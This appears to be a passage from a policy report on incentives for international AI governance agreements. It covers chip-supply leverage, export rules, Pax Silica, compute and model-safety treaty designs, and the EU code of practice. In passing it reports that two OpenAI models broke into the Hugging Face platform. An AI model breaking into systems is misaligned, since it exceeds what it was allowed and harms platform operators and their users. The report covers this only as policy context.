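A sunset clause on an early advantage works best if the country holding the advantage does not gain from delay. Intelsat's interim terms continued until members agreed on a replacement, which took three years longer than planned. If the American quota had instead fallen by five percentage points a year from January 1970, the United States would have had a stronger reason to finish the negotiations. A gradual reduction towards a known formula also avoids the risk of an abrupt end, which could cause a system that depends on its members' money to collapse while they argue.

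Published criteria should apply to founders as well as newcomers, and members should settle the measure before they know who will benefit. A single measure can become outdated or encourage countries to inflate it, much as a known base year encourages them to inflate production. Using several measures with fixed weights reduces these risks, provided that members agree on the weights at the start. The nuclear agency's experience suggests that agreeing on weights is hard once governments can calculate the result.

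Someone other than the members who already benefit should judge whether applicants meet the criteria. An independent panel would spare applicants the open-ended demands that WTO members can make of countries seeking to join, although governments may reject its decisions if they consider an applicant dangerous. As a safeguard, the agreement could let a large majority of members, such as three-quarters, overrule the panel.

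Drafters can give larger members more votes without giving any one of them a veto by allowing two ways to pass a decision. Under Intelsat's 1973 rules, a decision could pass with either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors. A member with 40 percent of the votes could block the first route alone, but it needed at least three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking the second.

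Amendment rules need the most care, because a state can normally opt out of an amendment unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten controls on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes separate majorities of developing and industrial countries. The decision binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it. In 1992 the parties used this procedure to move up the end of CFC production in industrial countries from 2000 to 1996, although they acted by consensus.

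Under the convention on pollution from ships, technical amendments take effect unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties with half of the world's merchant shipping. Such a rule would have dealt with the inertia that has delayed the nuclear agency's amendment since 1999. Fixing the required number of acceptances on the day of adoption would not have been enough, since 68 acceptances fell short even of the 96 needed in 2007.

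Automatic changes can also reduce membership, because some parliaments will not ratify a treaty that lets other countries alter its terms, and an outvoted government can withdraw. Drafters can limit automatic changes to the distribution of votes, seats and quotas, and leave new obligations to ordinary amendment.

### Whether a temporary reward can attract founders

A temporary privilege may still persuade a state to take the risk of going first, because governments, like investors, usually value early benefits more than distant ones. If they discount the future at a yearly rate r, a right that lasts n years is worth a fraction 1 − (1 + r)^−n of an otherwise identical permanent right. At 5 percent, a 20-year right is worth 62 percent of a permanent one, and a ten-year right 39 percent. A designer could compensate for the 20-year limit by giving the right about 1.6 times the annual value of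 the permanent one.

A reward also needs to last only as long as the state would otherwise regret joining. In the ten-state example, that period ends by the time all ten have joined. A permanent reward could defeat its purpose if it discouraged the latecomers whose membership makes the agreement worthwhile.

Intelsat is the best evidence that temporary privileges can attract a powerful founder, since the United States agreed from the start to a timetable for renegotiating its majority. But the United States could expect to remain influential afterwards because of its technology and its heavy use of the system. A founder that expected to fall behind might have demanded more.

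The seabed evidence is mixed. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) expected pioneer status to bring tangible advantages, and noted that companies and governments had together invested several hundred million dollars. Seven pioneers registered even though they had to give up half their areas and provide equally valuable sites for others. But most were state-backed, and none has started commercial mining, so nobody knows what the rights are worth.

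Four Western consortia that could have qualified never registered. Some of their governments, including the United States, refused to sign the convention, mainly because of its limits on production and its rules on sharing technology. These governments recognised claims under their own laws instead. The consortia's absence is therefore weak evidence about whether the limits on pioneer rights were too strict.

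Temporary rewards are least likely to satisfy a state that fears for its security. The five nuclear-weapon states would have been very unlikely to accept a treaty that ended their special status after 20 years, whatever it offered them in the meantime. If a state has a narrower fear, such as losing money it has invested, drafters may be able to address it with a specific guarantee. Intelsat's interim agreement required any permanent terms to protect the money members had already invested, and no amendment to its financial rules could impose new costs on a member without its consent. These protections covered every member, so a founder could give up its majority without risking its investment.

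## Designing the incentives of a compute agreement

A compute agreement would regulate a technology that depends on chips only a few companies can make. Members could supply those chips to states that join and withhold them from states that don't. The pressure this puts on outsiders depends more on whether the main supplier states are members than on how many states have joined.

### Who controls the supply of AI chips

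American companies design the leading AI chips but depend on Taiwan to manufacture them, South Korea for fast memory, the Netherlands for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and Japan for specialty chemicals (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*). O'Keefe (2024) reports in *Chips for Peace* that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made 90 percent of advanced AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of the lithography machines those chips require. Two Japanese companies produce about half of the world's silicon wafers for advanced electronics (Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*).

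AI chip suppliers are in a stronger position than nuclear suppliers ever were. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Competitors have tried to break into these steps because the profits are high, but most have failed.

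Withholding chips is also more costly than withholding uranium because, as O'Keefe points out, AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A ban therefore hurts many ordinary businesses in countries outside the agreement, and suppliers lose more sales.

### How concentrated supply changes the tipping point

Suppose ten states are considering a compute agreement. As in the earlier example, membership costs each member 4 and each member's effort gives every state a benefit of 1, so joining leaves a state 3 worse off than staying out. Three of the states supply chips, and an outsider can buy them as long as at least one supplier will sell. Once all three suppliers are members, any state that stays out loses access to chips, which leaves it 5 worse off.

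Every new member needs a reward of 3 until the third supplier joins. After that, each of the seven buyers gains 2 by joining and needs no reward. Recruiting the suppliers first therefore requires 9 in total rewards, while recruiting the seven buyers first requires 21 and leaves the remaining states under no more pressure to join than at the start.

The buyers then have a reason to stay, but the suppliers may not. With all ten inside, each state gets 6. A supplier that left would get 9, because the other nine would still restrain themselves and it would still have its own chips. Its departure would also let outsiders buy chips again, which would give the buyers a reason to leave.

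The buyers could pay each supplier 3 a year to stay. This would cost each buyer about 1.3, leaving it with 4.7, still more than the 4 it would get outside. Alternatively, the agreement could end if a supplier withdrew. A supplier that left would then get nothing instead of 9, so it would stay without payment. But each supplier could then threaten to end the agreement whenever it wanted a concession.

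A participation threshold could protect the suppliers at the start. If the agreement took effect only after all three suppliers and any two other states had ratified it, each member would gain 1 from the first day.

In the real supply chain, a government can block outsiders from building their own advanced factories where one of its companies controls a step, as ASML does. If several companies can do the same work, all of their governments have to cooperate. Including Taiwan is also complicated, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China would object to its joining as one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

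### The American diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that divided countries into three groups. The rule measured computing power against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Group | Countries | Limit on imports of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 18 close allies, including Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Britain | No national cap |
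| Middle tier | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100-class chips per country through 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States |
| Bottom tier | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Almost no imports |

To double its cap, a government had to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. Doubling the cap was a modest reward, since the American company xAI had already put about 100,000 such chips into a single data centre in 2024. A company based in a middle-tier country could also apply for approval to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met security requirements. A government that wanted more computing power could therefore gain more by helping a local company qualify than by signing an agreement.

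The tiers also caused resentment. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, which divided the Union's single market. The rule named the top-tier countries instead of setting a test that others could pass, so a middle-tier government could not be sure that adopting stricter controls would move it up.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Because the rule ended before it applied, nobody knows how many governments would have signed.

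The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping the tiers but treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and for using chips to strike deals with countries that could side with either the United States or China. It warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major markets. The administration turned to separate deals, including one for a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommended further partnerships in the Gulf, with safeguards to keep Gulf states from overtaking the United States in computing power.

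Separate deals can suit each country, but without a published schedule, governments have reason to hold out for better terms than their neighbours received.

### Pax Silica

Members of Pax Silica, the Trump administration's own grouping, commit to much less. The non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration* affirms a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed it in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India followed in February, sooner than observers had expected (Bhandari, *India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). The European Commission signed for the European Union in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement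 on expanding access to AI.

What members will receive is still unclear. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. The outlet could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or how much the department had spent. The department has also proposed the Silicon Highway, a system that would verify cargo and speed qualifying shipments through customs, beginning in Panama, and has offered up to $50 million for it.

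Faster customs clearance would be a cheap benefit to reserve for members, but under the Panama proposal it would depend on whether a shipment qualifies. A government would have a stronger reason to sign if only companies from member countries could become trusted shippers. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found that Pax Silica had no clear public-private projects yet and urged the group to announce concrete investments by its first anniversary in December 2026.

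On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, called for stronger enforcement of national rules protecting them, and proposed five working groups (Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026)). The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

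Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands was among Pax Silica's first seven signatories or the ten in San Francisco. Both already cooperate with American export controls, so their absence does not open the market to China. But without them, Pax Silica's most committed members do not control the steps that would matter most in a compute agreement.

European critics worry about the terms of membership as well as membership itself. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that American strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage, and that Europe bargains weakly because it lacks a coherent chip policy, even though ASML is European. In the ten-state example, a supplier in ASML's position could ask for a large reward, but European governments can do so only if they negotiate together.

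*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". Pax Silica is a poor foundation for an agreement that includes China because it aims to protect its members' technological lead. It also sets no limits on the AI systems that members build. Its working groups could still give suppliers practice in tracking chips and coordinating licences.

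### Licences for overseas data centres

A state that cannot import chips can rent them abroad. Chinese AI companies, for example, have used Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

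Some developers rely heavily on rented chips. The Business Times (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it can no longer rent chips at all. If a compute agreement controlled only shipments, outsiders could therefore easily get around it by renting chips.

The licensing rule also shows that the United States can impose restrictions on companies in other countries without an agreement. A data centre operator in a third country may have to choose between Chinese customers and American chips, but its government gets nothing in return for the lost business and has no say in the rule. A treaty could impose the same restriction while offering that government a vote and a guaranteed supply of chips.

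### Three proposed agreements

O'Keefe and Belfield each proposed in 2024 to turn American export controls into an agreement that other states could join. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would work alongside an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace combines safety regulation, benefit-sharing and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence goes much further and would halt the development of more capable general AI.

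| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | Draft treaty on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members get | The right to import large quantities of the newest chips | Subsidised access to AI models, computing capacity, training or cash | The right to operate large numbers of AI chips under supervision |
| What outsiders lose | Large purchases of the newest chips | Chips, large-scale cloud computing and access to high-risk models | AI chips and the equipment to make them, with possible sanctions |
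| Who governs | The agency sets and monitors safeguards, and members control exports | An international body negotiates standards, and members write them into law | The United States and China, each with a veto |

Belfield's plan needs few founding states, since the companies that matter are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state without approved safeguards could not import large quantities of advanced chips until it complied. Belfield adds that once such a system exists, states have an incentive to take part even if they initially disagreed with it, which is the kind of pressure Gruber described.

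Belfield also acknowledges that restrictions encourage smuggling and rival chip industries. Critics could object to dividing states into those that may hold the technology and those that may not, as they do with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China might see the plan as hostile, but Belfield replies that current controls already exclude China and that the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

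Chips for Peace offers more to states that neither make chips nor train large models. O'Keefe wants prospective recipients to help design the benefits from the start, partly because China may offer technology on easier terms. But he warns that a member could accept chips and model files, then leave and keep them. Computing time in another member's data centre is a safer reward because the host can withdraw access.

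Special hardware could also make chips revocable. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop without a regularly renewed digital certificate. Many governments would hesitate to run hospitals or banks on chips that a foreign power could disable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that chips with expired permissions could fall back to a limited set of ordinary uses, but that this would be very difficult in early versions.

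The superintelligence treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Members would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) and move it into a monitored facility within 120 days.

The treaty would give its founders unusual powers. The executive council would begin with only the United States and China and could act only if both agreed. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions. A training run above the lower limit would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a French laboratory could not start one if either country's inspectors refused.

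The draft justifies this arrangement on the grounds that the two countries lead in AI and that few governments would need to agree on a change. Council members would also pay the regular budget. These are reasonable grounds for a special role at the beginning, and making China a founder avoids the danger of leaving it outside. But the draft sets no date for ending the two vetoes. The council could expand only if both founders agreed, so their position could last long after other countries had caught up.

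### Whether the leading state would join

Access to chips gives little leverage over the United States, which designs them and would weigh an agreement against its chances in a race.

In the hardware-guarantees study's model, a state prefers the agreement to racing if U × (1 − d) × p is below 1, the value assigned to cooperation. U is the value of winning the race, d is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both have a value of 0.

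| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | The state joins if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 percent | 74 percent |
| 1.5 | 20 percent | 83 percent |
| 2 | 10 percent | 56 percent |
| 2 | One in three | 75 percent |

With the values in the first row, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning gets 1.08 from racing and stays out of the agreement. Its rival, with a 20 percent chance, gets only 0.27 from racing and would gain 0.73 by cooperating. The rival could therefore offer the leader a concession worth 0.1 and still be much better off. It might accept more inspections or let the leader keep a larger share of computing power.

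The model probably makes an agreement look somewhat too attractive, because most governments would rather lose a race than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the first row would fall from 74 to about 68 percent.

By slowing China, chip controls raise the American chance of winning and so reduce the American interest in an equal agreement. They also give China more to gain from an agreement that lifts the controls. An agreement could therefore lift them in exchange for Chinese concessions that the United States values, such as early inspections.

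The same inequality determines whether members stay, but p is now the chance of winning after cheating first. If inspectors discover cheating quickly, p stays close to one half, since the other side can respond before it falls far behind. But if members keep all their chips, a breakdown of the agreement could start an especially fast race. This is one reason for an agreement to control the chips themselves as well as how developers use them.

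### When the limits should end

A leading state may be more willing to join if it knows when it can leave. The draft treaty on superintelligence would stay in force until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Finke instead recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

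A fixed end date is easy to verify but has little connection to whether AI has become safe. Developers who expected the limits to end could spend the last year preparing a rapid expansion. A member that wanted to resume development could also let the limits lapse by refusing to agree on conditions or an extension. Intelsat's interim terms, by contrast, stayed in force until a permanent agreement replaced them.

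Finke would also let a member withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened that member, such as an outsider preparing to overtake the members. The fastest-built frontier data centre to date took about four months, so members would have time to respond. The notice period is short for a treaty, as only 28 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had one of four months or less.

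The threat of losing access to new chips would do little to deter a large member from leaving, because the member would keep the chips it already had. The threat would be more serious for a small member that rented its computing power. A compute agreement therefore gives small members a stronger reason to stay than it gives large ones, although large members could do more damage by leaving.

### How long access to chips will remain an incentive

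In the ten-state example, the threat to withhold chips works only while an outsider would lose more than 3 by going without them. Other sources of chips, more efficient training and freely available models could all reduce that loss below 3.

China is the most likely alternative source of chips. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which advocates a complete ban on sales to China, describes Chinese production as severely constrained and at least a generation behind. More neutral estimates also show a large gap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest data centres, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

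These figures suggest that China could not soon replace Western suppliers for many other countries. But Chinese chips are already useful in China. TechNode reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's latest chips handled substantial live traffic for one of its models. A small country outside the agreement might need only enough chips to run a few such services, and China could supply that many as a political favour.

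More efficient training is a faster-moving problem. The draft treaty on superintelligence assumes that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold. A capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^24 in just over four years at the slower rate, or in a little over two and a half years at the faster one.

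The effect on small clusters is also large. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If training methods became six times more efficient over a year, the same chips could then produce an equally capable model in about four months. The draft would therefore restrict research on more efficient methods, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

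Fixed compute limits can also miss important models. In 2024, Belfield described 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

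Countries that only want to use AI lose less by staying outside the agreement if they can use open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) estimated that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A country outside the agreement still needs chips to run such a model for millions of people, but not the thousands needed to train one. If China joined and restricted new releases, the gap would probably widen, although nobody could recall the models already published.

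Belfield expects stockpiling chips to offer outsiders little protection, because they become outdated so quickly. That is true in a race, but an agreement that limited training would keep older chips useful for longer, making it more tempting to stockpile them before the agreement began.

The evidence suggests that access to chips can help a compute agreement attract members for several years, but the agreement needs to offer other benefits by the time this leverage weakens. Computing time, technical help and shared safety research would give members reasons to stay even if chips became easy to buy.

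### A sample package

The package below is an example for an agreement that limits large training runs but lets members use existing AI systems. Countries would need to negotiate its dates and percentages.

| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Start | The agreement takes effect when the United States, China, the Netherlands and the places that make 90 percent of advanced AI chips have accepted its rules |
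| Offer | Members can buy chips and rent computing power under published safeguards, and poorer members receive free computing time |
| Penalty | From the third year, members stop large chip sales and large-scale computing services to outsiders, except those that pass the entry test without joining |
| Early reward | States that admit inspectors in the first two years get faster export licences and extra computing time, both ending after year five |
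| Expiry | Extra votes for founders shrink from year six and end in year ten, while members decide every five years whether to renew the training limits |
| Entry test | A state joins 90 days after an independent panel confirms that it has declared its large clusters, licensed large training runs and admitted inspectors |

Under the starting condition, the suppliers join before outsiders face a penalty. The condition names the United States and China because limits on AI would be dangerous if either stayed out, and the Netherlands because ASML's machines have no substitute. It measures the other suppliers by production, which lets Taiwan count without requiring other governments to recognise it as a state. If a named country later left, the remaining members could suspend their obligations.

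The two-year delay gives other states time to join and pass the necessary laws. Small purchases would remain free of controls, sparing universities and ordinary businesses. Exempting non-parties that meet the same safeguards follows the Montreal Protocol and would strengthen the legal case for the trade restrictions. No state's allowance would depend on how many chips it already owned, so states would not gain a larger allowance by inflating that number.

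Rewarding early members with computing time that would otherwise go unused takes little from latecomers, because that time cannot be saved for later years. Hosts could also withdraw the reward from a member that broke the rules.

The founders' voting privileges are separate from the training limits, so the privileges would end even if members still considered the limits necessary. If members could not agree on whether to renew the limits, the limits would continue for two more years while they negotiated. The United States and China might refuse to give up votes on matters they consider vital to their security. Instead of a permanent veto, the agreement could guarantee only that each can keep its own inspectors and withdraw on four months' notice.

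The most difficult term for the United States would be letting China buy the chips that American controls now deny it. American negotiators could phase in these sales, starting with chips that cannot form large clusters and adding others after successful inspections. China would then receive more chips as the United States gained confidence that the limits were working, and both sides would lose something if the process stopped.

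## Designing the incentives of a model-safety agreement

A model-safety agreement would set rules for testing, securing and releasing advanced AI models. Its members could offer other states access to their markets, shared test results, early warning of incidents and the use of advanced models. They could not rely on withholding one scarce input, as members of a compute agreement could with chips. Most of the benefits they could offer would be worth little while membership is small, and would become more valuable as the members' share of the AI market grows.

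### What members could offer

Suppose a developer could earn $100 million a year from a model worldwide, and meeting the members' safety rules would cost it $20 million a year. Members ban models that break the rules. If they make up 10 percent of the market, the developer loses only $10 million by ignoring the rules, so it gives up those customers. If they make up half the market, it would lose $50 million, so it complies. The threshold is a market share of 20 percent, the cost of compliance divided by worldwide earnings.

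The developer's government might still stay outside, because its companies can comply on their own. To attract governments, the agreement must tie some benefit to membership, for example by accepting safety tests only from member states. Companies then have a reason to press their government to join, as American chemical manufacturers did over the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Early warning is valuable because AI incidents can cross borders. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, has warned that such incidents are likely to recur (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But members would gain little by hiding an urgent warning from outsiders, since an attacker could use compromised computers in non-member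 countries to attack members. It would be safer to warn everyone and reserve technical details and help with repairs for members.

Access to advanced models is a riskier incentive. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the American government put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, and that one of them, Fable 5, briefly went offline worldwide. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that cutting off access overnight would hurt the AI companies as well as their European customers. The United States later withdrew the controls, but the episode gave European companies another reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models, which they can run on their own hardware.

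The best open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, so losing access to closed models would set most outsiders back by little more than that. But in cyber defence, a head start could matter a great deal. Developers could let members' security agencies use each new model to find and fix security weaknesses before its general release. The advantage would last only weeks, but each release would renew it, giving members a continuing reason to stay.

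### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would make market access depend on what governments do. The system would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its law, and its own regulator supervises its developers.
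3. The organisation checks the state's rules and supervision, and certifies the state if they meet the standards. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
5. They also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.
6. After a transition period, a state needs both restrictions in its law to keep its certificate.

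Each government would rather let others do the punishing, so the last step penalizes governments that don't enforce the rules. A certified state that kept trading with an uncertified one would lose its own certificate, and the other members would then have to restrict trade with it too. A government could safely avoid enforcing the rules only if many others did the same.

Leaving inspections to national regulators also protects trade secrets, because foreign officials would not need to enter a country's AI laboratories. A state without enough inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

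The plan borrows from existing bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Aviation offers some evidence that a system for certifying governments can work. The United States assesses whether other governments supervise their airlines according to international standards. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the higher rating in 2023. But Mexico's airlines depended heavily on the American market, and few countries have companies that depend as much on selling AI to a single foreign market.

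The proposed import ban would be hard to enforce because a car designed with the help of an uncertified country's AI looks like any other car, just as electronics cleaned with CFCs contained no detectable trace of them. Members could more easily restrict AI models and services that foreign companies sell directly to their citizens. Even this narrower ban would have to satisfy WTO rules on discrimination.

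A large uncertified state would be a bigger problem. If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban many goods made with American AI or abandon the rule. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could begin and expand later, and that it might help a wider negotiation succeed by giving governments an alternative if the talks failed. Starting small is plausible for testing and incident reporting, but a few small markets could not afford a broad import ban.

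Governments could also use certification as a political weapon. Trager and colleagues want a board that includes states with and without leading AI companies, and technical and civil society experts. Such a board could prevent one country from controlling admissions, but governments would also need published criteria to show when the board had treated an applicant unfairly.

### The conditional treaty

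*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals like this one and suggests a different kind of agreement. The treaty would cover every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each model during development and have access to its inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty is conditional because development can continue as long as the risk remains acceptable.

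| | Jurisdictional certification | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian AI | Civilian and, ideally, military AI |
| What officials check | A state's rules and supervision | Large models, and their developers' security and risk management |
| Result of failing | Other states restrict trade | The developer pauses work on the model |
| Founding members | A small group can begin | The United States and China are both necessary |
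| Main incentive to join | Access to members' markets and AI inputs | A lower risk of catastrophe |

The conditional treaty would control dangerous models more directly but give states less reason to join. Scholefield and colleagues considered three additional incentives (joint research, shared benefits and trade) and judged the last two most promising, but their list of treaty provisions includes none of the three. A state with a leading developer would therefore be tempted to free ride, since joining would expose its own companies to a pause.

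A participation threshold that named the United States and China would keep either country from staying out and free riding on the other. But each would still have to believe that it could detect a secret training run by the other. The proposal therefore includes inspections, reporting by companies that rent out computing power, and tracking of chip sales.

Scholefield and colleagues also cite research that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. This supports adding a trade incentive to the treaty, but less strongly than it seems to, since governments may comply with trade treaties mainly because they already want more trade.

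### Sharing benefits with states that have no leading developers

Market access is a weak incentive for a country whose companies do not sell advanced AI. Money, training, computing time or access to models may work better. Trager and colleagues want their proposed organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI technology with its members. Other researchers, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest combining market access with benefit-sharing in a broad framework convention, a treaty that starts with general duties and adds detailed protocols later.

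Countries that lead in AI might agree to share the benefits because doing so would help their companies win customers abroad. This motive makes the offer more credible, but recipients could end up with whatever those companies most want to sell. Recipients should therefore help choose the benefits, as O'Keefe recommends for Chips for Peace.

As in a compute agreement, access that a host can withdraw is safer for donors than files that a departing member could keep, but riskier for recipients. A guaranteed notice period of, say, a year would make the offer more attractive without making it permanent.

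### What the European Union's code of practice offered

The European Union has already used access to its market to influence AI developers. Its AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models sold in the Union, wherever the developer is based. In July 2025 the Union added a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a standard way to show that they comply with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

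According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Signatories also have some influence over the details through their membership in a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently.

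The European Commission offered an extra reward for signing early. Until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. Like the Montreal Protocol's grace period, this reward ended on a fixed date and did not disadvantage companies that signed later. It probably had little value, though, because the Commission could not yet fine any developer under the rules for general-purpose models.

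Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove in other ways that it follows the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

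Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked developers of the most advanced models additional questions about risk.

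*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than thirty developers received requests and that the copyright questions went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office. If so, cooperation brought some relief. But signing the code did not spare companies from scrutiny, since by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about recent safety incidents.

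According to Uuk, several organisations and researchers urged European leaders that month to have the Commission follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. A developer that can keep its market access with an inaccurate declaration has less reason to meet those obligations.

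### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched on 9 November 2026, offers signatories no market access. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, which included six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted one of the companies, Sakana AI of Japan. Neither list included the United States, China, Google or Meta.

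The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and set up a public repository for them. Developers promised to disclose known risks, support independent testing "where appropriate", and maintain ways to shut down the models they control. The signatories also committed to sharing information about incidents, but agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for doing so would help.

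*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call lacked teeth. The call also gives other governments little reason to sign. Anyone will be able to read the public repository, so joining gives a government no extra access. A confidential channel for incident reports could become a members-only benefit, but the signatories have not agreed to build one.

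The United States has meanwhile promoted its own pact. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The table compares some of the main developers' choices.

| Developer | EU code | White House commitment | Paris Call |
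|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Not among the first six | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |

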